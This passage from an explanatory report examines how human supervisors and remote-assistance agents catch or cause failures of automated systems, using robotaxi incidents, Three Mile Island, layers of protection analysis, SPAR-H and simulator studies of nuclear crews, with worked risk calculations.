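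The second effect is less certain than the first, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the aid also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but it could mean they were slightly weaker readers. The gap on unmarked cancers was much larger, though, and remained when the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays (54% against 33%).

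It is unclear how much harm this does in ordinary screening. The aid failed far more often in the experiment than in an earlier trial, where the same readers had learned to trust it. In that trial of 50 readers, the aid made no significant difference to average performance. But an average can hide harm in some cases and benefit in others, and Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warn in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that common assessment methods may miss such effects.

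A safety driver could be misled in a similar way. If the car continues smoothly towards a pedestrian, the driver may infer that it has detected the pedestrian and is about to slow down.

### When people are good at what machines find hard

Dependence can also make human supervision more effective. Suppose the person in the driverless car example misses only 1% of failures in the machine's hard situations, instead of 60%. If we multiplied the averages, we would predict a 20-fold reduction in accidents, but the true reduction would be 74-fold, because the person misses the smallest share of failures in the situations where most of them occur.

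People seem to handle some situations better than machines. Koopman gives a construction worker holding a stop sign as a hard case for driving software, but most drivers can tell at a glance whether the worker is directing traffic. Stanislav Petrov recognised a false missile warning by using background knowledge that the warning system lacked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) cites unusual road closures as a situation in which Aurora's driverless trucks benefit from a person's judgment.

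Strigini and colleagues point out that an aid that was especially good at finding the cancers readers miss could be very valuable even if it was much worse than other aids at finding the rest. A company choosing a monitor or training a supervisor should likewise care most about how well the monitor or supervisor performs where the main system is weak.

Assuming negative covariance without measuring it is risky. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment that found it, using programs with deliberately planted errors, but they call the case contrived and see no way to justify the assumption for a real system. Negative covariance is more likely between people and machines, because they differ more than two programs do. But a supervisor who is excellent at reading a worker's gestures may be poor at spotting a pedestrian at night. A person who sees the road only through the car's cameras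 may also be blinded by the same glare as the car.

### How robotaxi companies organise remote assistance

Remote assistance uses people's strengths by having them answer a car's requests for help in situations its software has trouble interpreting. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The ratio may have changed since then, because Waymo has kept growing. By August it was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

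The agents answer questions from the cars rather than watch them. When a car is unsure, it sends a question to a shared pool, and an available agent with the right training answers it and then returns to the pool. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated remote assistance in 2026, Waymo said that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A car can reject an agent's advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites a case in which a Waymo car followed a wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus.

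Markey's report discusses latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, at length. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and other companies reported averages of about 100 to 300. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely but much less to an agent answering a request from a stopped car. Waymo relies on the car, not remote assistance, to avoid imminent collisions.

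Agents are more likely to be in short supply when a car has stopped. One agent can serve 43 cars because the cars usually need help at different times, but a single event can leave hundreds needing help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply.

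According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), its cars had few problems during the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

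SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so both ways of getting a car moved were overloaded at the same time.

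In the covariance formula, a situation counts as hard for the person whenever help is likely to fail, for whatever reason, even if the question is easy. Most drivers can judge whether a dark junction is clear, but the power cut made more cars need an answer and made each car less likely to get one quickly.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo told the March hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

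*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, argues that a minimal risk condition, the supposedly safe stop a car makes while it waits for help, should have to meet some minimum standard. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should receive a lower automation rating. He adds that if the power cut had brought down the mobile network, the cars could not have received any remote assistance. Waymo and Aurora both design their vehicles to pull over if they lose contact. An earthquake could force hundreds of cars to do this at once, on damaged roads with few places to stop. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

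### How a backlog grows

The following calculation is illustrative and does not use Waymo's real request rates, which are secret. Suppose 10 agents are available to answer questions about dark traffic lights and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Normally 15 questions arrive each minute, and waits are short. Then a power cut raises the number to 25. If $\lambda$ questions arrive each minute and the agents can answer $\mu$, the backlog after $t$ minutes and the wait for a new question are

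$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad W = \frac{B}{\mu}.$$

| Minutes since the surge began | Questions waiting | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.25 minutes |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 15 minutes |

After eight minutes, every car that sends a new question waits more than two minutes. If the surge ends after an hour and questions fall back to 15 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 5 a minute, so they need another hour to clear it. Three extra agents at the start would have prevented the backlog, since 13 agents can answer 26 questions a minute.

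The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores the extra work that waiting cars can create. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the power cut, and he suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can let delays cause further delays. If every 10 waiting cars caused one more question a minute, the backlog after 20 minutes would be about 320 instead of 100. The size of the fleet would eventually limit the backlog, but by then most of the cars in the area would be stuck.

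These delays would barely change an average response time. In the example without blocking, the hour of surge and the hour of recovery would add less than a fifth of a second to the yearly average wait. Waymo's average of a few seconds therefore doesn't rule out very long waits on the one evening when they matter most.

Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. In the example, cutting requests by a quarter would keep them below the agents' capacity. This is a sensible remedy for power cuts, but a flood or an earthquake would lead to different requests, and Waymo may need to prepare for each separately.

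Outsiders cannot check whether a company has enough agents for such an event. To estimate how long cars would wait in the next power cut, a regulator needs the number of agents, the number of requests in the busiest minutes and the time each answer takes, but only the number of agents is public. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, and all seven refused to say. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests alone and the rate per mile keeps falling. That objection is fair when the number is used to measure autonomy, but a regulator would use request counts to estimate waiting times.

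## When an intervention causes harm

A human supervisor can cause an accident by intervening when the system is working correctly. A supervisor may brake hard for a shadow and be hit from behind, or tell a stopped car to drive on when it should wait. Safety engineers call a wrong intervention an error of commission and a missing one an error of omission. The catch probability accounts only for omissions, so on its own it can greatly overstate how useful a supervisor is.

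### Harm prevented minus harm added

Suppose that in a million trips a machine would fail badly 10 times, and a person prevents 6 of these failures. The person also intervenes 1,000 times without need, and each needless intervention has a 0.5% chance of causing equal harm. That adds 5 accidents, so the total falls only from 10 to 9. If $F$ is the number of failures, $C$ the catch probability, $N$ the number of needless interventions and $h$ the chance that each one causes an accident, then

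$$\text{accidents} = F(1 - C) + Nh = 10 \times 0.4 + 1{,}000 \times 0.005 = 9.$$

The person does more good than harm only while $FC$ is larger than $Nh$. In this example, the two are equal when $h$ is 0.6%, barely above the assumed 0.5%. A company would need records of many thousands of needless interventions to tell those two values apart, so it might not know whether its supervisors were helping.

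Better vigilance has limited value here because a person who caught all 10 failures would still cause 5 accidents by intervening needlessly. Halving the needless interventions, without catching more failures, would cut the total from 9 accidents to 6.5.

A useful supervisor can become harmful as the machine improves. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, the machine alone would have 1 accident per million trips. A supervisor who behaves as before would prevent 0.6 accidents per million trips but cause 5, raising the total to 5.4. To break even, they would have to cut their needless interventions from 1,000 to 120. People become less willing to react when real failures are rare, which reduces needless interventions, but remedies that make them readier to react can bring those interventions back.

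The assumption that all accidents are equally harmful matters too. If each of the machine's failures kills ten people and each accident caused by the supervisor kills one, the supervisor reduces deaths from 100 to 45, even though the number of accidents hardly changes. A supervisor who prevents catastrophes may be well worth having even if they cause some minor collisions.

### Waymo and the school buses

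From September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children and had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo blamed its software for the early incidents. In a later one, a car stopped correctly but drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to students who were getting off, and along the other side of the bus.

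Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. The software then wrongly classified some cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the feature overrode the rule to stay stopped, so the cars moved off.

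Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, five of them in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. In a letter, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

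On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on an Austin street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened, drawing on video. It was daylight and clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody was hit.

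The agent was wrong, because the signals were active. This was an error of commission, since the car had been stopped, as the law required, until the agent answered. The November fix was for cars that moved out of the bus's way on their own, and it could not have corrected a person's wrong answer.

The software was right to stop and request help, but it could not determine in good light that the bus had its signals on, and it treated one person's "No" as sufficient reason to proceed. Without an answer, the car might have waited or might have passed the bus anyway, since Waymo's cars often resolve their own queries before an agent replies.

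Nobody has yet explained why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely cause, since the stop arms were still out after the answer. The cars streaming past the bus may have misled the agent, because traffic normally keeps moving when a bus's signals are off. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

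By mid-January, the number of times Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses in Austin had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

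On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. That is troubling, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while schools were open for roughly nine months between the fix and the query. If there had been 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

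Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the real numbers are confidential. So outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents after the fix began with a wrong answer from a person. If many did, better driving software alone would not end them. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

### Collisions under remote driving

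Waymo's agents advise its cars, while Tesla's remote operators can also drive theirs, at up to 10 miles per hour. Some have crashed while doing so. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) uses Tesla's crash reports to the regulator to describe three such collisions.

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
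| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

More recently, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, five of which happened while a remote operator was driving. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over.

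These reports aren't enough to estimate how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over. Five collisions in 500 remote drives would be a rate 100 times higher than five in 50,000. Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't indicate how often interventions fail. Motorhead contrasts Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 reports since 2021 never mention a remote driver at the time of a crash. At least for Waymo, this is because the company chose not to drive cars remotely, so the comparison doesn't show how well its staff would do so.

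The collisions show that the risk of intervening has to be weighed against the risk of leaving the car where it is. A car on a dead-end road is in little danger while it waits for someone to fetch it, so even a small chance of hitting something can outweigh the benefit of moving it. The same chance would be worth taking to move a car stuck on a railway crossing.

### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode an automatic protection that was working correctly. A valve had stuck open without their knowledge and was letting cooling water escape. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Two and a half minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

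They did this because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure. Normally a high level there meant that the reactor was full. But the stuck valve was at the top of that tank. As water and steam escaped through it, the pressure fell and water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water up into the tank, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water.

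The operators at Three Mile Island had been trained never to let the pressurizer tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water, which would have been a reasonable response if the plant had been in the condition they believed it was in. About half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have remained a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

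The supervisor in the worked example causes harm in 0.5% of needless interventions, more or less by chance. An operator who misunderstands the state of the plant is much more dangerous, because each new reading seems to confirm the mistake and they keep acting on it. Skill and attention offer little protection against this, since the operators noticed the rising level promptly and responded as they were trained to.

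### Who may overrule whom

Designers can let the machine reject unsafe advice, limit what the person can do, or require a second person to agree. Each measure reduces the harm from mistaken interventions but can also block the person when the machine is wrong.

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this if it has good evidence of its own, such as a pedestrian standing in the path that an agent suggests. The Austin car had asked precisely because it was unsure, so it had little basis for a refusal. Its designers could still have made it weigh the answer against what it had seen. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are on, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

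$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.08.$$

An 8% chance is far too high for driving past children, so the car should stay where it is and ask again.

The same arithmetic makes a machine reject correct human advice when its own estimate is wrong but very confident. If a car assigns a 99.9% probability to an obstacle that doesn't exist, it will still assign 91% after a human agent correctly reports that the road is clear, so it will remain stuck. This is a real problem because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

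Limits on an operator's speed and authority reduce the damage from mistakes, not the number of mistakes. A car at 2 miles per hour has a twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 10. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles. The company told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's higher limit gives its operators more freedom but allows harder collisions. However, a slow rescue may be too late if the software fails and leaves a car on a railway crossing. Moving 20 metres takes about 22 seconds at 2 miles per hour and 4.5 seconds at 10.

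Getting a second person to confirm an intervention takes time. The example supervisor catches 75% of failures with 10 seconds available, but only 38% if a colleague needs 4 of those seconds to agree. In the worked example, a delay that cut the prevented failures from 6 to 3 would be worthwhile only if the colleague blocked enough needless interventions. The total would be 9.5 accidents if the colleague blocked half of them and 8 if the colleague blocked four-fifths, compared with 9 without a colleague.

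Confirmation makes more sense at a school bus, where waiting is safe. If two agents both answered "No" and made their mistakes independently, the probability that the signals were on would drop from 8% to about 0.1%. If the second agent repeated half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both looked at the same unclear image, the probability would still be about 4%. A second person therefore helps most when they assess the situation independently. Their presence alone is not enough, since the Tesla that hit the barricade had a safety monitor aboard. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the crash report, describes that car's movements.

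A sensible rule for most vehicles is that anyone may stop the car at once, but an instruction to go needs the agreement of the car or a second person. This is because stopping unnecessarily at a bus causes a short delay, while going when the car should have stopped could kill a child. The rule fails where stopping is dangerous or where people disagree about which action is cautious. The operators at Three Mile Island thought it was cautious to cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The NRC afterwards told operators to keep emergency cooling running until measurements showed that the water was well below its boiling point. If the pumps start by mistake, operators must accept the unwanted water while they check.

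## Estimating the reduction before deployment

Before a system goes into use, its developers have no record of how often people catch its failures, so they have to forecast the rate. They can assume that the person reduces risk by a standard amount, estimate the person's error rate from the details of the task, or simulate the machine and the person together.

### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layers of protection analysis in the 1990s. The analyst takes one cause and one accident at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the layer does not work when needed. For a person, this is one minus the catch probability.

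Suppose the valve that controls the flow into a petrol tank sticks open once in 100 years. An automatic shutoff then fails to close a second valve 1 time in 100. If it fails, an alarm sounds, and an operator who should close a third valve by hand fails 1 time in 10. The tank overflows

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Without the operator, it would overflow once in 10,000 years.

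This estimate covers only one cause. If ten different faults each make the tank overflow once in 100,000 years, the total is again once in 10,000 years. Operators can also cause accidents, for example by opening the wrong valve during routine work. The 1 in 10 does not account for these errors, so the estimate needs to include them as separate causes.

### When a person counts as a layer

Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) lists four conditions for any layer of protection. It must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, capable of stopping the accident, kept in working order, and proven to achieve the failure probability that the analyst chose. The tank's operator would not be independent if the alarm used the same level sensor as the automatic shutoff, or if the operator's own mistake had caused the overfilling. To be capable, the operator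 needs enough time to reach the valve and enough strength to turn it. Regular drills keep the response in working order. Proof is the hardest condition to meet because a site has trouble measuring its own rate of human error, so some companies give people no credit for reducing risk.

An operator's response to an alarm is usually credited with reducing risk tenfold. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British safety regulator HSE, separates alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 from those that reduce it by more. A company that claims more than a tenfold reduction must treat the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system, which brings in the stricter requirements of the process-industry standard IEC 61511. The standard allows an operator to be part of such a system, so a company can claim more than tenfold, but it has to do much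 more to justify the figure.

According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies count no risk reduction from an operator's response to an alarm, while others count up to a hundredfold reduction. For the tank, the estimated overflow frequency could therefore range from once every 10,000 years to once every million years with the same equipment and operator.

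The credit also has to cover more than the person. HSE counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to stop the accident as one function. If the sensor fails 2% of the time, the alarm 1%, the operator 5% and the hand valve 2%, all independently, the whole function fails

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.097$$

of the time. An operator who succeeds 95% of the time is therefore only just good enough for a tenfold credit. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to make sure that the function really succeeds 90% of the time.

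Some companies check the claim case by case. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that judges whether a failure probability of 0.1 is realistic, based on the quality of the alarm and the time operators need to decide and act. The supervisor in the earlier examples would not qualify, because catching 62% of failures means a failure probability of 0.38. A tenfold risk reduction is more plausible for a plant operator with half an hour to close a valve than for a driver with a few seconds to brake.

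### Building up an error rate

Human reliability analysis replaces the standard allowance with an estimate for a particular task. Risk analysts at the US nuclear regulator use a fairly simple method called SPAR-H. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it, and the same steps work for the tank.

The analyst starts by defining the failure, here "the operator does not close the hand valve before the tank overflows", and splits the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis runs from noticing the alarm to deciding what to do, and action is turning the valve. SPAR-H uses a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action rate reflects slips in simple acts such as pressing a button.

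The analyst then adjusts both rates for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a set of levels, and each level has a multiplier. Most stay at 1 unless the analyst has evidence that the factor really affects this task. Suppose the operator has barely enough time to work out what is happening, which multiplies the diagnosis rate by 10, and everything else is normal. The two rates are then 0.1 and 0.001, and the probability of failing at one or the other is

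$$0.1 + 0.001 - 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.101.$$

This is close to the standard allowance of 1 in 10, but it depends heavily on one judgment about time.

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Operator's probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the operator needs | none (failure is certain) | 1 |
| Barely enough | 10 | 0.101 |
| Slightly more than enough | 1 | 0.011 |
| Up to twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.002 |

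Careful analysts could also easily disagree about whether to count stress. High stress doubles both rates, which would raise the result from 0.10 to 0.20. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice, so an analyst might leave stress out if time pressure is its only cause. But they also tell analysts to include stress caused by time pressure when they rate stress.

None of the eight factors directly covers how rarely the operator has to act. People miss more of what they seldom see, so this omission matters more for a safety driver who has to notice a car's mistake unaided than for an operator responding to a loud alarm.

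SPAR-H also has a suggested minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 for a single error. Whaley and colleagues justify it with the rate of fatal heart attacks among men aged 40 to 50, which they put at about one per million hours. An analyst who claims that an operator fails only once in a million times has to consider the chance that the operator dies at the controls, and many other unlikely events that analyses normally omit. Whaley and colleagues expect error rates between 0.1 and 0.0001 for most responses to an accident.

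### Adding dependence

The tank calculation so far assumes that the operator is no more likely to fail when the automatic shutoff has failed. SPAR-H corrects for dependence with formulas from THERP, an older method introduced in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The formulas were meant for successive human tasks, but Whaley and colleagues note that a hardware failure can also make a later human failure more likely.

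If $k$ is the operator's failure probability without dependence, the formulas give the following results for $k = 0.1$.

| Dependence | Formula | Operator's probability of failure | Overflows per year | Reduction due to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0.10 | 0.000010 | 10-fold |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.145 | 0.000015 | 6.9-fold |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.23 | 0.000023 | 4.4-fold |
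| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.000055 | 1.8-fold |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 0.000100 | none |

Dependence also limits what better training can achieve. Even an operator who would otherwise never fail ($k = 0$) reduces overflows at most sevenfold under moderate dependence and twofold under high dependence.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

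$$P(\text{operator fails} \mid \text{shutoff failed}) = a + (1-a)k.$$

The degree of dependence $a$ is 5% for low, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. It can be understood as the share of shutoff failures whose cause also makes the operator fail. Suppose 20% of shutoff failures happen because a level sensor has stuck at a normal reading, and the operator's alarm and display rely on the same sensor. The operator always fails in those cases and fails 10% of the time in the rest, which is 28% overall, so the tank overflows 0.000028 times a year. An engineer can estimate the 20% from maintenance records, which is better than choosing between "moderate" and "high" by intuition.

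Yang and Park report that the original THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its dependence percentages and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. In a preliminary analysis of student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator, they estimated degrees of dependence between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. These figures suggest that dependence can be much stronger than THERP's "moderate" level, but each rests on only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions. Pairs with no such trials would have given an estimate of zero, but none were among the eight.

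Whaley and colleagues think analysts should not assume dependence between whole tasks by default. They look for a reason the same misunderstanding would persist, such as misleading readings or a situation that resembles a familiar one. A new alarm or someone new to the situation can correct the misunderstanding and remove the dependence.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

Researchers have tested these methods by having analysts predict how often nuclear operators would fail in a simulator. The largest test is *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014). Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated accidents at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. The accidents were a burst steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, which cool the reactor. Each accident had an easy and a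 difficult version.

Small complications made crews fail much more often. All 14 crews found and isolated the burst tube in the easy version. In the difficult version, radiation readings that would normally point to the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to find and isolate it within the required limits.

The analysts' predictions for the same tasks varied widely. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, they differed by up to a factor of 100 for the burst tube and by about a factor of 10 for the loss of water. No method gave consistently cautious or optimistic estimates, so a regulator can't get a safe estimate by requiring a particular method.

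Many of the methods were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, which matter most for catastrophic risk. One team estimated a 2.5% chance that crews would fail a task that every crew failed. The team used a simplified method related to THERP and assumed that crews had nothing left to diagnose once they started the right written procedure, but the crews had to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they worked through it.

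By contrast, analysts overestimated dependence. In the difficult loss-of-water accident, two of three water-level readings were faulty, and 7 of 10 crews started an emergency cooling procedure too late to keep the steam generators from drying out. All seven then started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most analysts had used THERP's rules to predict that a first failure would make the second much more likely. One team put the chance of a second failure at 31%, which would give all seven crews only about a 7% chance of succeeding. Seven crews is a small sample, but the result fits the view that new information can lead people to correct an earlier mistake. In line with this view, analysts using the NRC's newer dependence model assess how the first failure changes the situation in which people take the next action.

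The simulator results can't confirm low error rates. When none of 14 crews fails, the data are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8. The results can show that a prediction of 2.5% was far too low for a very hard task, but not whether an easy task has an error rate of 1% or 0.1%.

A later American study had several teams use the same method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that nine teams made predictions for four crews at a US plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method mostly agreed within a factor of about 10, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Analysts differed in how they broke down tasks, how much time they thought crews needed, and whether they assumed that crews would correct their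 own mistakes. Many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, which all four crews failed. Studying the task in more detail helped analysts understand it but did not always make their predictions more accurate.

Predictions can improve when analysts see real results. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Dang and colleagues describe a team whose predictions of how crews would handle a simulated burst tube were mostly poor. After seeing how the crews had performed, the team adjusted its approach, and its predictions for a simulated loss of water were very close. This is encouraging for developers who can run simulator trials before deployment, but it is only one team, and the same crews took part in both simulations, so the adjustment might not work as well for other crews.

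### Simulating rare failures

Multiplying probabilities leaves out how events interact in time. Whether a car collides depends on its speed, when its software fails and how the supervisor responds, and a simulator can vary all three together over many runs. If simulated rain impairs both the software and the supervisor, the simulation also produces the dependence between their failures, so analysts don't have to assume how strong it is.

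Catastrophes are so rare that ordinary simulation wastes nearly all its runs. To estimate a probability of $p$ with a standard error of 10%, a developer needs about $100/p$ runs, or 10 million for an accident with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling cuts this number by simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then giving each accident a smaller weight to compensate. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the simulator produces them, the estimate after $N$ runs is

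$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{accidents}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The driverless car from the discussion of dependence has about 60 accidents per million situations. The person misses 60% of the machine's failures in hard situations and 5% in easy ones.

Now suppose the simulator makes half the situations hard and makes the machine fail half the time in both kinds. In 1,000 runs, there will be about 250 failures in hard situations, of which the person misses 150, and 250 in easy ones, of which the person misses about 12. A hard situation with a machine failure really occurs 0.01% of the time but makes up 25% of the runs, so each of those 150 accidents gets a weight of 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004. A machine failure in an easy situation really occurs about 0.001% of the time, so those accidents get a weight of about 0.00004. The estimate is

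$$\frac{150 \times 0.0004 + 12 \times 0.00004}{1{,}000} \approx 0.00006,$$

or 60 per million, as it should be. Its standard error is about 7.5%. Ordinary simulation would need about 3 million runs to be as precise.

The developer has to know roughly which situations are dangerous to choose these conditions well. If the simulator almost never produces a situation that causes many real accidents, such as a junction with dark traffic lights, a typical batch of runs will contain none of those accidents. The estimate will then be too low, and its calculated error will be misleadingly small.

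### How errors in the human model affect the tail

The simulated person's behavior is usually based on experiments, recordings of real driving or expert judgment. Importance sampling corrects for how often the simulator produces a situation, but not for a wrong assumption about what a person does in it. A developer who had tested supervisors mainly in easy situations would still estimate about 6 accidents per million instead of 60. More runs would reduce the random error in that estimate without bringing it closer to 60.

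The choice of response-time distribution matters most when the supervisor has plenty of time to respond. The supervisor in this example takes 6 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The table compares a normal distribution with a lognormal one, which has the same average and standard deviation but a longer tail of slow responses.

| Time available | Too late, normal distribution | Too late, lognormal distribution |
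|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.8 |
| 12 seconds | 1 in 740 | 1 in 93 |
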